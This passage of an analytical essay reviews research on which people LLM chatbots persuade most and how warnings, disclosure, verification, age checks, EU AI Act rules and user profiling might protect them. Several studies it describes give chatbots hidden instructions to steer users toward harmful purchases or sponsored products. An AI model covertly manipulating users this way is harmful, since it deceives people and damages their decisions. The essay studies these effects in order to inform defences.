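The result for need for cognition is harder to interpret. People who enjoyed thinking were slightly harder to persuade in the experiments with the consistently wrong adviser, but reported more change in Talk2AI. They may have absorbed more of the LLM's arguments, as careful readers might when a chatbot supplies many reasons. Or they may have enjoyed the discussion and credited it with more change than it caused. To separate these explanations, Talk2AI would have needed a control group that discussed something unrelated but answered the same questions about climate change or health misinformation. If a trait went with higher answers in both groups, that would be little evidence of a link to persuasion.

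Other evidence also suggests that trust matters, including the puzzle experiments and Lin and colleagues' exploratory results from Canada. Trust may matter more for puzzles than for political persuasion because someone who can't solve a puzzle has little to go on except the AI's answer, whereas a voter who distrusts an LLM can still find its argument about taxes convincing.

### Can LLMs persuade only susceptible people?

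The title of the Talk2AI paper claims that LLMs can persuade only certain people, which is stronger than saying that some people are more susceptible than others. If that were true, the persuasive effect on everyone else should be about zero. Talk2AI can't show this, because it had no comparison group and so didn't measure a persuasive effect on anyone.

The Abu Dhabi experiment provides a rough test of how much trust matters. Compared with no conversation or a balanced one, talking to an LLM instructed to argue the conservative side multiplied the odds of choosing that side by 2.16. Talking to one instructed to argue the liberal side multiplied the odds of choosing the conservative side by 0.65. The odds ratio between the two is therefore about 3.3. The best estimate is that each standard deviation of trust multiplies this ratio by 1.20, which would make it about 2.8 for people whose trust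 is one standard deviation below average and 2.3 for people two below.

If each standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds ratio by 1.55, the highest value in the interval, the odds ratio for people two standard deviations below average (roughly the least trusting 2%) would still be about 1.4. The effect would vanish among them only if that multiplier were about 1.8, which is outside the interval. This assumes that trust has the same influence across its whole range, and very few participants would have been at the bottom of it. Still, the result counts against the idea that distrustful people are immune.

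The comparison with human experts also counts against the claim. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was significantly more persuasive than the humans in nearly every group they examined. Unless the humans pushed people away from the position they were arguing for, the AI must have persuaded people in nearly all of those groups.

These findings don't rule out a minority whom LLMs can't persuade. An average effect in a group of distrustful people could come from half of them changing their views and half not, even if no trait measured in these studies distinguishes the two halves. But the evidence better supports a difference of degree between people than a division into people LLMs can persuade and people they can't.

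### Who argues back

People's beliefs about AI may also affect how they behave during the conversation. In the experiments Tomaino describes, people who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. The researchers assigned these beliefs at random, which avoided the problem in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, where people guessed whether their opponent was an AI.

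In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans. Many said this was because an AI can't really hold an opinion or because its position is fixed in advance.

Trust could therefore have two opposing effects. Someone who thinks a chatbot just repeats its programming may doubt what it tells her, which should make her harder to persuade. But she may also not bother to answer it, which should have the opposite effect. If these effects roughly cancel out, a trust questionnaire would predict very little, as it did in Abu Dhabi. Nobody has tested this. Researchers could ask people beforehand whether they trust AI and whether they think an argument can change a chatbot's position, then count how often they object during the conversation.

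Other research on how people respond to an AI source is mixed. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages* describes experiments in which people who thought a message came from an AI were more open to the opposing side's position, more willing to share its arguments and less hostile towards that side. But Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points, and most people believed the labels.

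Readers can't argue with a written message, so a label that works by discouraging argument should have little effect there. This fits Tomaino's explanation. The Stanford results don't contradict that explanation, because people can be open to a position without adopting it.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

Trust should matter most when an adviser is dishonest. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people each made three imaginary decisions about either purchases (such as a fitness tracker) or emotional problems (such as a conflict with a friend). Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options included a product that probably didn't exist and one with hidden subscription costs. People rated the options before and after discussing them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

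The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The first gave neutral advice. The second had a hidden instruction to steer people towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same instruction and a list of manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. All three received the person's personality scores.

| Version | Switched to a harmful option: purchases | Emotional problems |
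|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the neutral version and 62.3% with the version that had a hidden aim, but the difference is large either way. The list of tactics made almost no difference. Most people still found the manipulative versions helpful.

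Sabour and colleagues also looked for traits linked to bad decisions, scoring each decision as 1 for a switch to the good option, −1 for a switch to a harmful one and 0 for no change. For purchases, people with lower self-esteem did worse (*p* = 0.03). People who were unemployed (*p* = 0.08) or trusted AI more (*p* = 0.09) also tended to do worse, but not significantly. For emotional problems, people who put more weight on social norms and returning favours did better (*p* = 0.008).

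The researchers describe these traits as factors in susceptibility to manipulation, but their model has no interaction between the traits and the version of GPT-4o. It therefore estimates each trait's average relationship with decisions across all three versions, including the neutral one. For trust, this average could be badly misleading, because trusting people should make worse decisions with a manipulative adviser but better ones with a neutral adviser. If one point of trust lowered the score by 0.03 with each manipulative version and raised it by 0.03 with the neutral one, the average would be −0.01. This matches the researchers' estimate, though very different patterns could also produce it.

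Adding the interaction would address the problem, but the study had only about 39 people for each combination of adviser and type of decision. The researchers also tested more than a dozen characteristics for each type of decision, and neither significant result would remain so after a Bonferroni correction. For safety, they excluded anyone who reported a current physical or mental illness, which may have removed some of the people most vulnerable to a manipulative adviser.

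### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these experiments except Talk2AI measured the effect of one or a few short sessions. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that tiny shifts could add up as people return to the same assistant. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in an eight-week experiment. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued about an economic policy, a second used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

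The open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the covert chatbot, which shifted them by 0.034. Secrecy is unlikely to explain the difference. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories, although a more general warning did reduce political persuasion in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). It is more likely that people heard less argument from the covert chatbot, since someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and help with emails gives it few chances to discuss economic policy.

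Even with an average effect this small, a minority could be susceptible. If one person in ten responded to the covert chatbot and nobody else did, they would have moved by about 0.34 standard deviations, as far as the average person moved after the open conversation. Identifying them would be difficult. If the 3,160 participants were divided equally between the three groups, the difference in effect between two halves of the sample would have a standard error of almost 0.09 standard deviations before any adjustment for people's earlier views, which is more than twice the average effect.

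Outside an experiment, the trait that matters most may be how often someone discusses politics with a chatbot. Two people who would respond identically to the same argument will end up with different views if one asks an AI about tax policy every evening and the other never does. Experiments that give everyone the same conversation remove this difference. To measure it, researchers would have to record how often politics comes up in different people's ordinary chatbot use.

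## Defences that findings about susceptibility could support

Shi and colleagues studied who is easily persuaded partly so that others could prepare countermeasures. Such findings could help people decide whom to protect, what to teach and what to forbid, and each decision needs different evidence.

Deciding whom to protect requires knowing who responds to the protection as well as who is susceptible. Suppose a chatbot moves trusting people by 12 points and sceptical people by 8. A warning reduces the effect by 2 points for the trusting people, most of whom ignore it, and by 6 points for the sceptical ones. A company that can warn only half its users would prevent more persuasion by warning the sceptical ones, even though they are less susceptible.

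Education can reduce susceptibility only if it addresses a cause that teaching can change. Teaching can't change a customer's age, for example, but it may get her to check a claim before acting on it. Decisions about what chatbots should be forbidden to do depend more on the chatbot's behaviour and the harm that results than on users' traits, which matter only if the law singles out particular groups.

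A warning that makes people discount everything a chatbot tells them will protect them from a fraudulent investment adviser, but it will also stop them from learning that two of their medicines interact dangerously. Researchers therefore need to test defences on accurate information as well as on manipulation, and few have done so.

### Warnings about persuasion

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans, who discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The LLM argued against each participant's initial view unless that view was near the middle of the scale. Before the discussion, some participants read warnings that LLMs can make honest mistakes, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an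 issue. These warnings reduced the shift in opinion by 48% (36.8% to 59.5%). In the second experiment, also telling participants which position the LLM would argue for made no detectable difference.

The size of the reduction is less certain than this interval suggests. When the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the shift by 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift among people who saw no warning. The two calculations give different weights to the topics and experiments. Some of the 8.4-point shift may also have come from people with strong views drifting back towards the middle, which would happen without any persuasion. If so, the warnings removed more than a quarter of the persuasion.

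People's general trust in AI barely fell (by 0.8 points out of 100, not significant), which the researchers take as a sign that the warning protects specifically against political persuasion. But a question about trust doesn't show whether people would still accept a correct answer from an AI. Every LLM in these experiments had instructions to persuade, so nobody tested the warning on an honest one. The reported effects are averages over all participants, so they don't show whether the warning protected some kinds of people more than others.

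Telling people a chatbot's aim seems to protect them more than telling them only that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. People moved 12.6 points towards the policy with no label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Those who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, moved 6.3 points.

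The plain label follows Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which since August 2026 has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. The label gave people in this experiment almost no new information, because at least 98% in every group recognised the chatbot as an AI. People who saw the instructions looked harder for flaws and silently argued more against the chatbot. Tomaino's participants argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, so disclosure may work partly by giving people a reason to resume arguing.

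Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that disclosure worked differently on people who had supported the policy and those who had opposed it. However, they discuss this test alongside results for anger and counterarguing, so it may not have covered changes in opinion. A test on opinions would also have had little statistical power. By Gelman's reasoning, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two halves of the sample only if it was at least about 7 points, as large as the average effect of disclosure. If disclosure had protected one half by 9 points and the other by 5, the researchers would probably have missed the difference.

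The researchers also told the chatbot to rely on facts and evidence, but didn't compare how disclosure affected people's acceptance of true and false claims. An honest vaccination campaign that disclosed its aim might lose some of its effect too. Participants who saw the instructions rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

### Warnings that an AI is politically biased

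*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a warning can make people less likely to accept accurate information. Its 2,144 American participants each believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that every job an immigrant takes leaves one less for citizens. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

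Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A second group read this too, along with facts about donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chosen to tie him to that party. A third group read only that AI systems can be biased, without being told in which direction, and a control group read nothing.

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the false claim fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 after the longer one. The longer warning therefore reduced the correction by 28% (16% to 40%). It also lowered the share of people who completely abandoned the claim from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warning without a direction had no detectable effect.

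People who saw the longer partisan warning wrote and argued more, so they didn't simply stop paying attention. Such resistance would help against a dishonest chatbot, but here it protected mistaken beliefs. A politician who wants voters to keep a false belief could use the same warning against an accurate chatbot.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant differences in the warning's effect by party, strength of partisanship, hostility to the other party, trust in AI or self-rated knowledge of the topic. As in the disclosure experiment, this is weak evidence that everyone responded equally. The longer warning changed the outcome by about 0.34 points on average, but the researchers could reliably detect a difference between two halves of the sample only if it was at least about 0.48 points.

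### Playing the part of an LLM

A teacher might instead explain how LLMs come to produce persuasive text. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the role of an LLM in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, then choose between pairs of replies to earn a reward. Some exercises involve writing persuasive messages or recognising emotional appeals. The control group watched a video about the history of AI.

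The 274 participants then each chatted with one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no good reason, and the third recommended hotels, featuring some of them. The money was imaginary, but the researchers asked participants to treat it as real.

| Request | Agreed after the video | Agreed after the training |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
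| Give money for no good reason | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Book a featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The overall reduction was only just significant (an odds ratio of 0.58, *p* = 0.045), and none of the three individual reductions was significant. Agreement fell about as much for the charity as for the manipulative request, and most for the hotels. On this measure, the training made people more resistant in general without making them better at telling good requests from bad ones.

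The amounts people paid are slightly more encouraging. Counting people who gave nothing as zero, the average payment to the charity was about $47 after the video and $50 after the training, while the average payment to the manipulative chatbot was about $20 after the video and $11 after the training. But only 11 people in each group paid the manipulative chatbot anything, so a few large payments could have produced this difference.

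The training raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings didn't predict who agreed to the requests. Fan and colleagues therefore can't say what people learned that made them more resistant. They adjusted for education, trust in AI and experience with AI, but didn't report whether the training's effect varied with any of these. With fewer than 50 people for most combinations of training and request, they could have detected only very large differences. None of the three requests tested whether people still accepted accurate information.

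### Checking a chatbot's answers

Checking an AI's answers should protect people from false ones without making them reject accurate ones, because accurate answers will usually pass. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people and a health assistant that gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants either had no way to check the answer, saw only an icon warning that it might be wrong, could press a button to check it, or had to press the button before continuing.

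In an experiment described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), nearly half the people given the option of checking the assistant's information by pressing a button did so. Trust in the assistant fell only among people who pressed the button. They may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the optional button's effect is hard to judge. Because the assistant always gave false information, the experiment didn't test how checking affects trust in accurate answers.

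In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, a chatbot that was right about half of them, and a button that opened a web search. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Of the 199, 82 consulted non-AI websites for every question and 63 never did. Whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the question, and people with more trust in chatbots checked less.

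Trust helped people when the chatbot was right and harmed them when it was wrong. For each standard deviation of trust, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.7 times as high when the chatbot was right and 0.7 times as high when it was wrong. Here is an invented example that fits these ratios:

| | Trusting person | Sceptical person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the chatbot is right | 80% | 70% |
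| Correct when the chatbot is wrong | 25% | 32% |
| Overall, if the chatbot is right half the time | 53% | 51% |
| Overall, if the chatbot is right 90% of the time | 75% | 66% |

Teaching people to distrust chatbots would therefore make them less accurate if the chatbots they use are usually right. Teaching them to be more familiar with AI looks better. People who rated themselves as more familiar with AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong (an odds ratio of 1.5) and not detectably worse when it was right. But familiarity was not randomly assigned, and people rated their familiarity and trust after answering the questions.

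People who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI search summary, were more accurate, but people who visited more ordinary websites weren't detectably more accurate. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, so an ordinary web search may work better for simpler facts. Still, an optional search button does little for people who don't use it, and the 63 who never did tended to be those who trusted chatbots most.

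### "Sponsored" labels in a bookshop

People can choose something even when they know a chatbot is promoting it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each picked a book from a real catalogue. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

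| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a "Sponsored" label and a briefing | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% |

The briefing told people that the chatbot would promote some of the books. Together, the label and briefing lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors imply an interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Active promotion had raised the rate by 34.4 points compared with neutral descriptions, so the label and briefing probably removed about a sixth of that effect, and at most a little over a third. People saw the label and briefing in a separate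 study three weeks later, so this comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment.

Disclosure may have worked better in the political experiments because people had opinions to defend. Someone looking for a novel loses little by taking a sponsored one, which may be as good as the rest. A label also identifies the sponsored book, but much of the persuasion came from how the chatbot described the others. It tended to add warnings about unsponsored books or describe them flatly. Salvi and colleagues suggest rules that would separate recommendations from commercial aims, or limit the techniques a shopping chatbot may use. The published results don't show whether the label helped some kinds of shoppers more than others.

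Warnings at the moment of persuasion may help more. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that monitors a conversation and alerts the user to tactics such as flattery or favouring a brand. In an experiment with 150 people, these alerts reduced compliance with manipulative recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Briefing people beforehand didn't significantly reduce compliance, nor did alerts that required a written response.

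Each of the five groups had only about 30 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Greater trust in AI was associated with greater compliance (*r* = 0.22), but this correlation combines all the groups and doesn't show whether the alerts protected more trusting people less. The alerts didn't make people better at flagging manipulation themselves, and 80% of participants flagged none. Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured compliance with manipulative recommendations, so we don't know whether the alerts also made people less likely to follow good advice.

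### Estimating who is a minor

When chatbot companies protect some users more than others, they most often do so by age. They used to rely mainly on the age people entered when they signed up, but several now also estimate it.

In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model that predicts whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. It uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, and patterns of use over time. If the model predicts that the user is under 18, or OpenAI is unsure of the user's age, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, and content that promotes extreme dieting. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie through Persona, an identity-checking company.

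Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, went further in November 2025 by barring people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. To check ages, it combined its own model for estimating age with outside verification services. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults and closes accounts that it concludes belong to minors.

Most of these measures control what a chatbot may discuss or whether a young person may use it at all, and don't directly limit persuasion. A 16-year-old with the restricted version of ChatGPT can still ask which party has the better tax policy and get a convincing answer. Advertising is an exception. When OpenAI announced plans for ads in ChatGPT, it said it would not show them to people who said they were under 18 or whom its model classified as minors.

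The persuasion experiments give little guidance on whether to treat minors differently, because the large ones recruited only adults. Companies and lawmakers have other reasons to treat minors differently, such as children's lack of experience and limited ability to consent. Knowing a teenager's exact age wouldn't show how easily that teenager is persuaded, and age estimates put some people in the wrong age group.

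### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids

European law also protects certain groups by restricting what AI systems may do to them. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

- it exploits a vulnerability of a person or group
- the vulnerability is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation
- the system aims to distort the person's behaviour materially, or has that effect
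- this causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because an effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended to distort anyone's behaviour.

The European Commission interpreted vulnerability broadly in guidelines published in February 2025. It included cognitive, emotional and physical susceptibilities that affect people's decisions, but only when they result from one of the three listed causes. Age covers both children and older people. Disability covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. A specific social or economic situation can include extreme poverty, membership of an ethnic or religious minority, or temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt.

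Loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, because anyone can be lonely. This matters for romance-baiting scams, whose operators look for lonely people. A chatbot that preyed on a lonely, healthy 40-year-old with a good salary would probably fall outside Article 5(1)(b). It could still break Article 5(1)(a), which bans harmful AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, whoever the target is.

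The requirement of significant harm also excludes much ordinary persuasion. A chatbot that steers a pensioner towards a sponsored novel for $7 is unlikely to cause significant harm, even when it succeeds. The Commission's examples of banned practices include an AI system that aims advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor neighbourhoods who are in severe financial difficulty.

### The law's categories and the measured traits

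The groups that Article 5(1)(b) protects are mostly ones that the experiments on AI persuasion haven't examined:

| Protected group | Do chatbots persuade its members more than other people? |
|---|---|
| Children | Unknown; the large experiments recruited adults |
| Older people | The only clear result, from Poland, suggests less, at least about elections |
| Disabled people | Unknown; Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported a current illness |
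| People in poverty or debt | Unknown; the large experiments mostly used income only as a covariate, if at all |

The best-supported predictors of susceptibility don't appear in the Act. People who start out disagreeing with a chatbot shift their opinions more, people who trust AI follow more of its wrong answers, and people who score lower on reasoning tests reject fewer of those answers. The Act covers reasoning ability only where a disability limits it.

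Adding all of these to the list would make little sense. Changing opponents' minds is the purpose of political argument, so a law that specially protected people from views they disagree with would restrict ordinary debate. Trust in AI is a better candidate, but it can change within one conversation, so a rule based on it might protect someone one day but not the next.

The law can also have good reasons to protect people who are no easier to persuade than anyone else, because being persuaded may harm them more. Suppose a chatbot persuades one in ten people to buy a worthless £300 training course, whether or not they are in debt. A buyer with savings may have to give up a weekend away, while one in debt may miss a rent payment.

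Experiments could still help a regulator show that a system exploits a vulnerability, which is harder than showing that it harmed someone. If a regulator suspected a loan company's chatbot of exploiting older people, it could randomly assign older and younger adults to that chatbot or a neutral one, using imaginary loans. A larger effect among the older adults would be evidence of a vulnerability due to age. If the effect were equally large in both groups, the regulator might have a stronger case under Article 5(1)(a), which requires showing that the chatbot used manipulative or deceptive techniques but not that older people were especially vulnerable to them.

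## Why sorting users by profile protects less than it seems

A company could use people's traits to predict which of its users are most susceptible, and give only those users a safeguard, such as warnings or a chatbot that isn't allowed to promote products. But most of the persuasion may happen among the users without the safeguard.

### A million users

Suppose a chatbot shifts the opinions of a million users. Of these, 200,000 are susceptible and shift by 6 points each, while the other 800,000 shift by 3. The total shift is 3.6 million points, and two thirds of it comes from the less susceptible users because there are four times as many of them. Susceptible users would have to shift four times as far as the others, instead of twice as far, to account for half of the total.

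The company has a classifier, a program that sorts people into groups, and it sorts 70% of each group correctly:

| | Susceptible | Not especially susceptible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140,000 | 240,000 | 380,000 |
| Not flagged | 60,000 | 560,000 | 620,000 |

Only 37% of the people it flags are susceptible, and it misses 60,000 who are. Now suppose a safeguard halves the chatbot's effect on anyone who gets it:

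| Who gets the safeguard | Share of the total shift removed | Points removed per person protected |
|---|---|---|
| 380,000 people chosen at random | 19% | 1.8 |
| The 380,000 people flagged | 22% | 2.1 |
| All 200,000 susceptible people and nobody else | 17% | 3.0 |
| Everyone | 50% | 1.8 |

The classifier accounts for only about 3 percentage points of the 22% reduction in persuasion, since choosing the same number of people by lottery would remove 19%. Even a perfect classifier would remove only 17%, because it would select far fewer people, although it would prevent more persuasion per person selected.

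Assuming that a classifier can sort 70% of each group correctly is also optimistic. In the Talk2AI experiment, the measured features explained only 17% of the variation in how much people said their views had changed.

### Prevention for a whole population

The same arithmetic applies to preventing disease. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) compares two approaches. A "high-risk" strategy finds the people most likely to fall ill and treats them, while a "population" strategy tries to lower everyone's risk a little. *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* (John) gives a minimum price for alcohol as an example of a population strategy.

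Rose pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In one of his examples, Down's syndrome, mothers aged 40 or over had by far the highest risk but only 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk but 51% of the affected babies, because they had 78% of all babies.

He also argued that studying differences between individuals can hide the main cause of a disease. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared people with and without lung cancer would find only differences in susceptibility and conclude that the disease was genetic. Persuasion studies without a control group have the same problem, because everyone in them talks to the chatbot.

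A measure can do a lot for a population while offering little to each person in it. Rose called this weakness of the population strategy the prevention paradox. In the example, most users would gain 1.5 points of protection and might never notice, so a small side effect can outweigh the benefit. As a warning, Rose cited a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved.

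For this reason he distinguished between removing a harmful exposure, which we can usually presume to be safe, and adding something to protect people, which needs evidence of safety. The same distinction is useful for chatbots. Deleting a hidden instruction to sell a product removes an exposure, and it's hard to see how this would hurt a customer. A warning adds something, and the one about political bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested made people less willing to give up false beliefs. A company therefore has a stronger case for deleting hidden sales instructions for everyone than for showing everyone a warning.

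Rose thought the two strategies could usually work together. If the company halved the chatbot's effect on all one million users and then halved the remaining effect on the people it had flagged, it would remove 61% of the total shift.

### When targeting still wins

Targeting makes sense when a safeguard places a heavy burden on each person who gets it, such as a delay before every purchase or a warning that makes people suspicious enough to reject good advice. Suppose we can measure this burden in the same points as the benefit. The safeguard spares the average flagged person 2.05 points and the average unflagged person 1.65. Protecting only the flagged people is then the best choice only if the burden is between 1.65 and 2.05 points per person. Below that range everyone should get the safeguard, and above it nobody should.

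That range becomes much wider if the harm is very unequal. Suppose each point of persuasion does ten times as much harm to a susceptible person as to anyone else, perhaps because susceptible people are more likely to act on bad medical advice. The safeguard then prevents the equivalent of 12 ordinary points of harm per flagged person and about 4.3 per unflagged person, so targeting is best if the burden on each person who gets the safeguard is between those two values. Targeting would prevent 32% of the total harm, compared with 50% if everyone got the safeguard, but would burden 380,000 people instead of a million.

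Treating a million patients costs far more than treating 380,000, but rewriting a chatbot's instructions costs about the same however many people use it. The downsides that matter are mostly those for users, and some safeguards, such as a ban on inventing discounts, have no downside for honest users.

### What a chatbot can infer from text

To sort users by trait, a company has to measure the traits. Few users would fill in a personality questionnaire, so the company would probably infer their traits from what they write. LLMs do this well for some traits and badly for others.

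Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people directly stated their demographics, then had an LLM, Llama 3.3 70B, guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored the guesses with weighted F1, which combines the share of each group's members the model identifies with the share of its guesses that are right. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a person's history contained most of the information about country and gender.

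The model did much worse on some groups than the averages suggest. It classified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella read its explanations and found that it relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that technical questions come from men and contemporary interests from young people. A company that relied on this model to find its older users would have protected none of them. Companies can also use users' stated ages and other account data, so they should do better than this, but the people a model misclassifies are often those who don't fit the stereotype of their group.

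Personality seems harder to infer. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), three LLMs rated American adults on the Big Five traits, using transcripts of interviews about their recent emotional and social experiences. The ratings barely matched the adults' own questionnaire scores. The highest correlation was 0.25 for a trait (conscientiousness) and 0.27 for a single questionnaire item.

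Suppose the susceptible fifth of users were exactly the fifth who scored highest on one personality trait, and the LLM's ratings of that trait had a correlation of 0.25 with users' actual scores. A classifier using those ratings would correctly identify only about 59% of susceptible users and about 59% of the rest. About 26% of the people it flagged would be susceptible, compared with 20% of people chosen at random.

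The models were fairly small and were given a single interview, and the questionnaire had only two items per trait, so its scores were imprecise. Newer models with access to months of conversation may do better. But even a perfect personality score would help only if personality predicted susceptibility, and the evidence for that is weak.

### Profiles that go out of date

Even an accurate profile can also flag the wrong people, because susceptibility depends on what the chatbot is trying to do. A company might learn which users oppose a new tax and protect them from a chatbot that argues for it. If the chatbot then argues against the tax, the users with the most room to change their minds are the tax's supporters, whom the company has left unprotected. If the chatbot instead asks users to sign a petition, the petition experiments suggest that the people most likely to sign because of the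 chatbot are those who already agree with it.

Different traits also seem to matter in different experiments, such as age in Poland and trust in AI in Canada. A company would therefore need new evidence for each kind of request, and again whenever it replaced the model.

Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When LLMs Manipulate* that vulnerability to a chatbot may not be a fixed personal trait. They gave 120 people neutral and manipulative responses and scored each person's vulnerability on an index of compliance, trust and emotional reaction. The average was 0.22 out of 1 for neutral responses, 0.46 for appeals to the common good and 0.58 for appeals to authority.

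This shows that the message matters, but the same people could remain the most vulnerable even as everyone's scores rose and fell together. To show that vulnerability isn't fixed, the researchers would need to check whether people kept the same rank from one kind of message to the next. The paper's main effect size (0.41) is about twice what its test statistics imply (0.19), so its figures need checking.

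A careful man may become easy to exploit in the month after his wife dies, or when he can't pay a debt. *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) uses a distinction from moral philosophy between inherent vulnerability, which everyone has because people depend on their health and on one another, and situational vulnerability, which comes from circumstances and may last for days or years.

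Stored profiles are poorly suited to short-lived situations. Suppose bereavement makes people vulnerable for three months and a company updates its profiles once a year. By the fourth month after an update, everyone on its list of bereaved users has recovered, and everyone bereaved since the update is missing from it.

Debt causes a different problem because it can make a person vulnerable in several ways at once. *When the Internet Gets Under Our Skin* lists types of vulnerability that the legal scholar Peter Cartwright identified in financial markets, including being more likely to give in to hard selling, having few affordable alternatives, struggling to get compensation, and suffering more from a bad choice. A test of how far a chatbot shifts someone's opinion would capture only the first.

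Helberger and colleagues argue that vulnerability is the normal condition of people in digital markets, because companies can keep experimenting until they find what works on each customer. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) similarly concludes that most consumers, if not all, may now experience vulnerability, and it proposes measures both for specific groups and for everyone. The degree of risk can still differ, and Helberger and colleagues say that a technically skilled user may be much harder to mislead than a naive one.

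### What profiling costs the people it sorts

The company in the example has to profile all one million users to find the 200,000 who are susceptible. The 620,000 it doesn't flag give up their privacy without getting any protection.

The information users give up can be very personal. According to *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), clues about a person build up over a conversation, and earlier research has shown that models can infer depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from text. Users can't easily prevent this by leaving things out. *Beyond PII* (2025) finds that tools for removing explicit details, such as names and cities, do little against indirect clues, such as a landmark that reveals the city. Researchers know less about which inferences people would accept than about what LLMs can infer, and *When Are LLM Inferences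 Acceptable?* (2026) aims to fill that gap.

Profiling also labels people. In the example, the company wrongly treats 240,000 users as especially easy to influence. It must either insult them by telling them or secretly give them a different product. Even people it flags correctly may object. A woman of 70 who wants blunt advice about her investments may not want to be given a gentler chatbot. Helberger and colleagues describe a long-standing criticism that consumer law stigmatises and patronises vulnerable groups by singling them out, and suggests that only weak people need protection.

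### A list of people to protect is also a list of targets

A fraudster could choose targets using the same information a company uses to decide whom to protect. In the example, 20 of every 100 people contacted at random would be susceptible, compared with 37 of every 100 on the company's list. If only susceptible people paid, using the list would nearly double a fraudster's average takings per contact.

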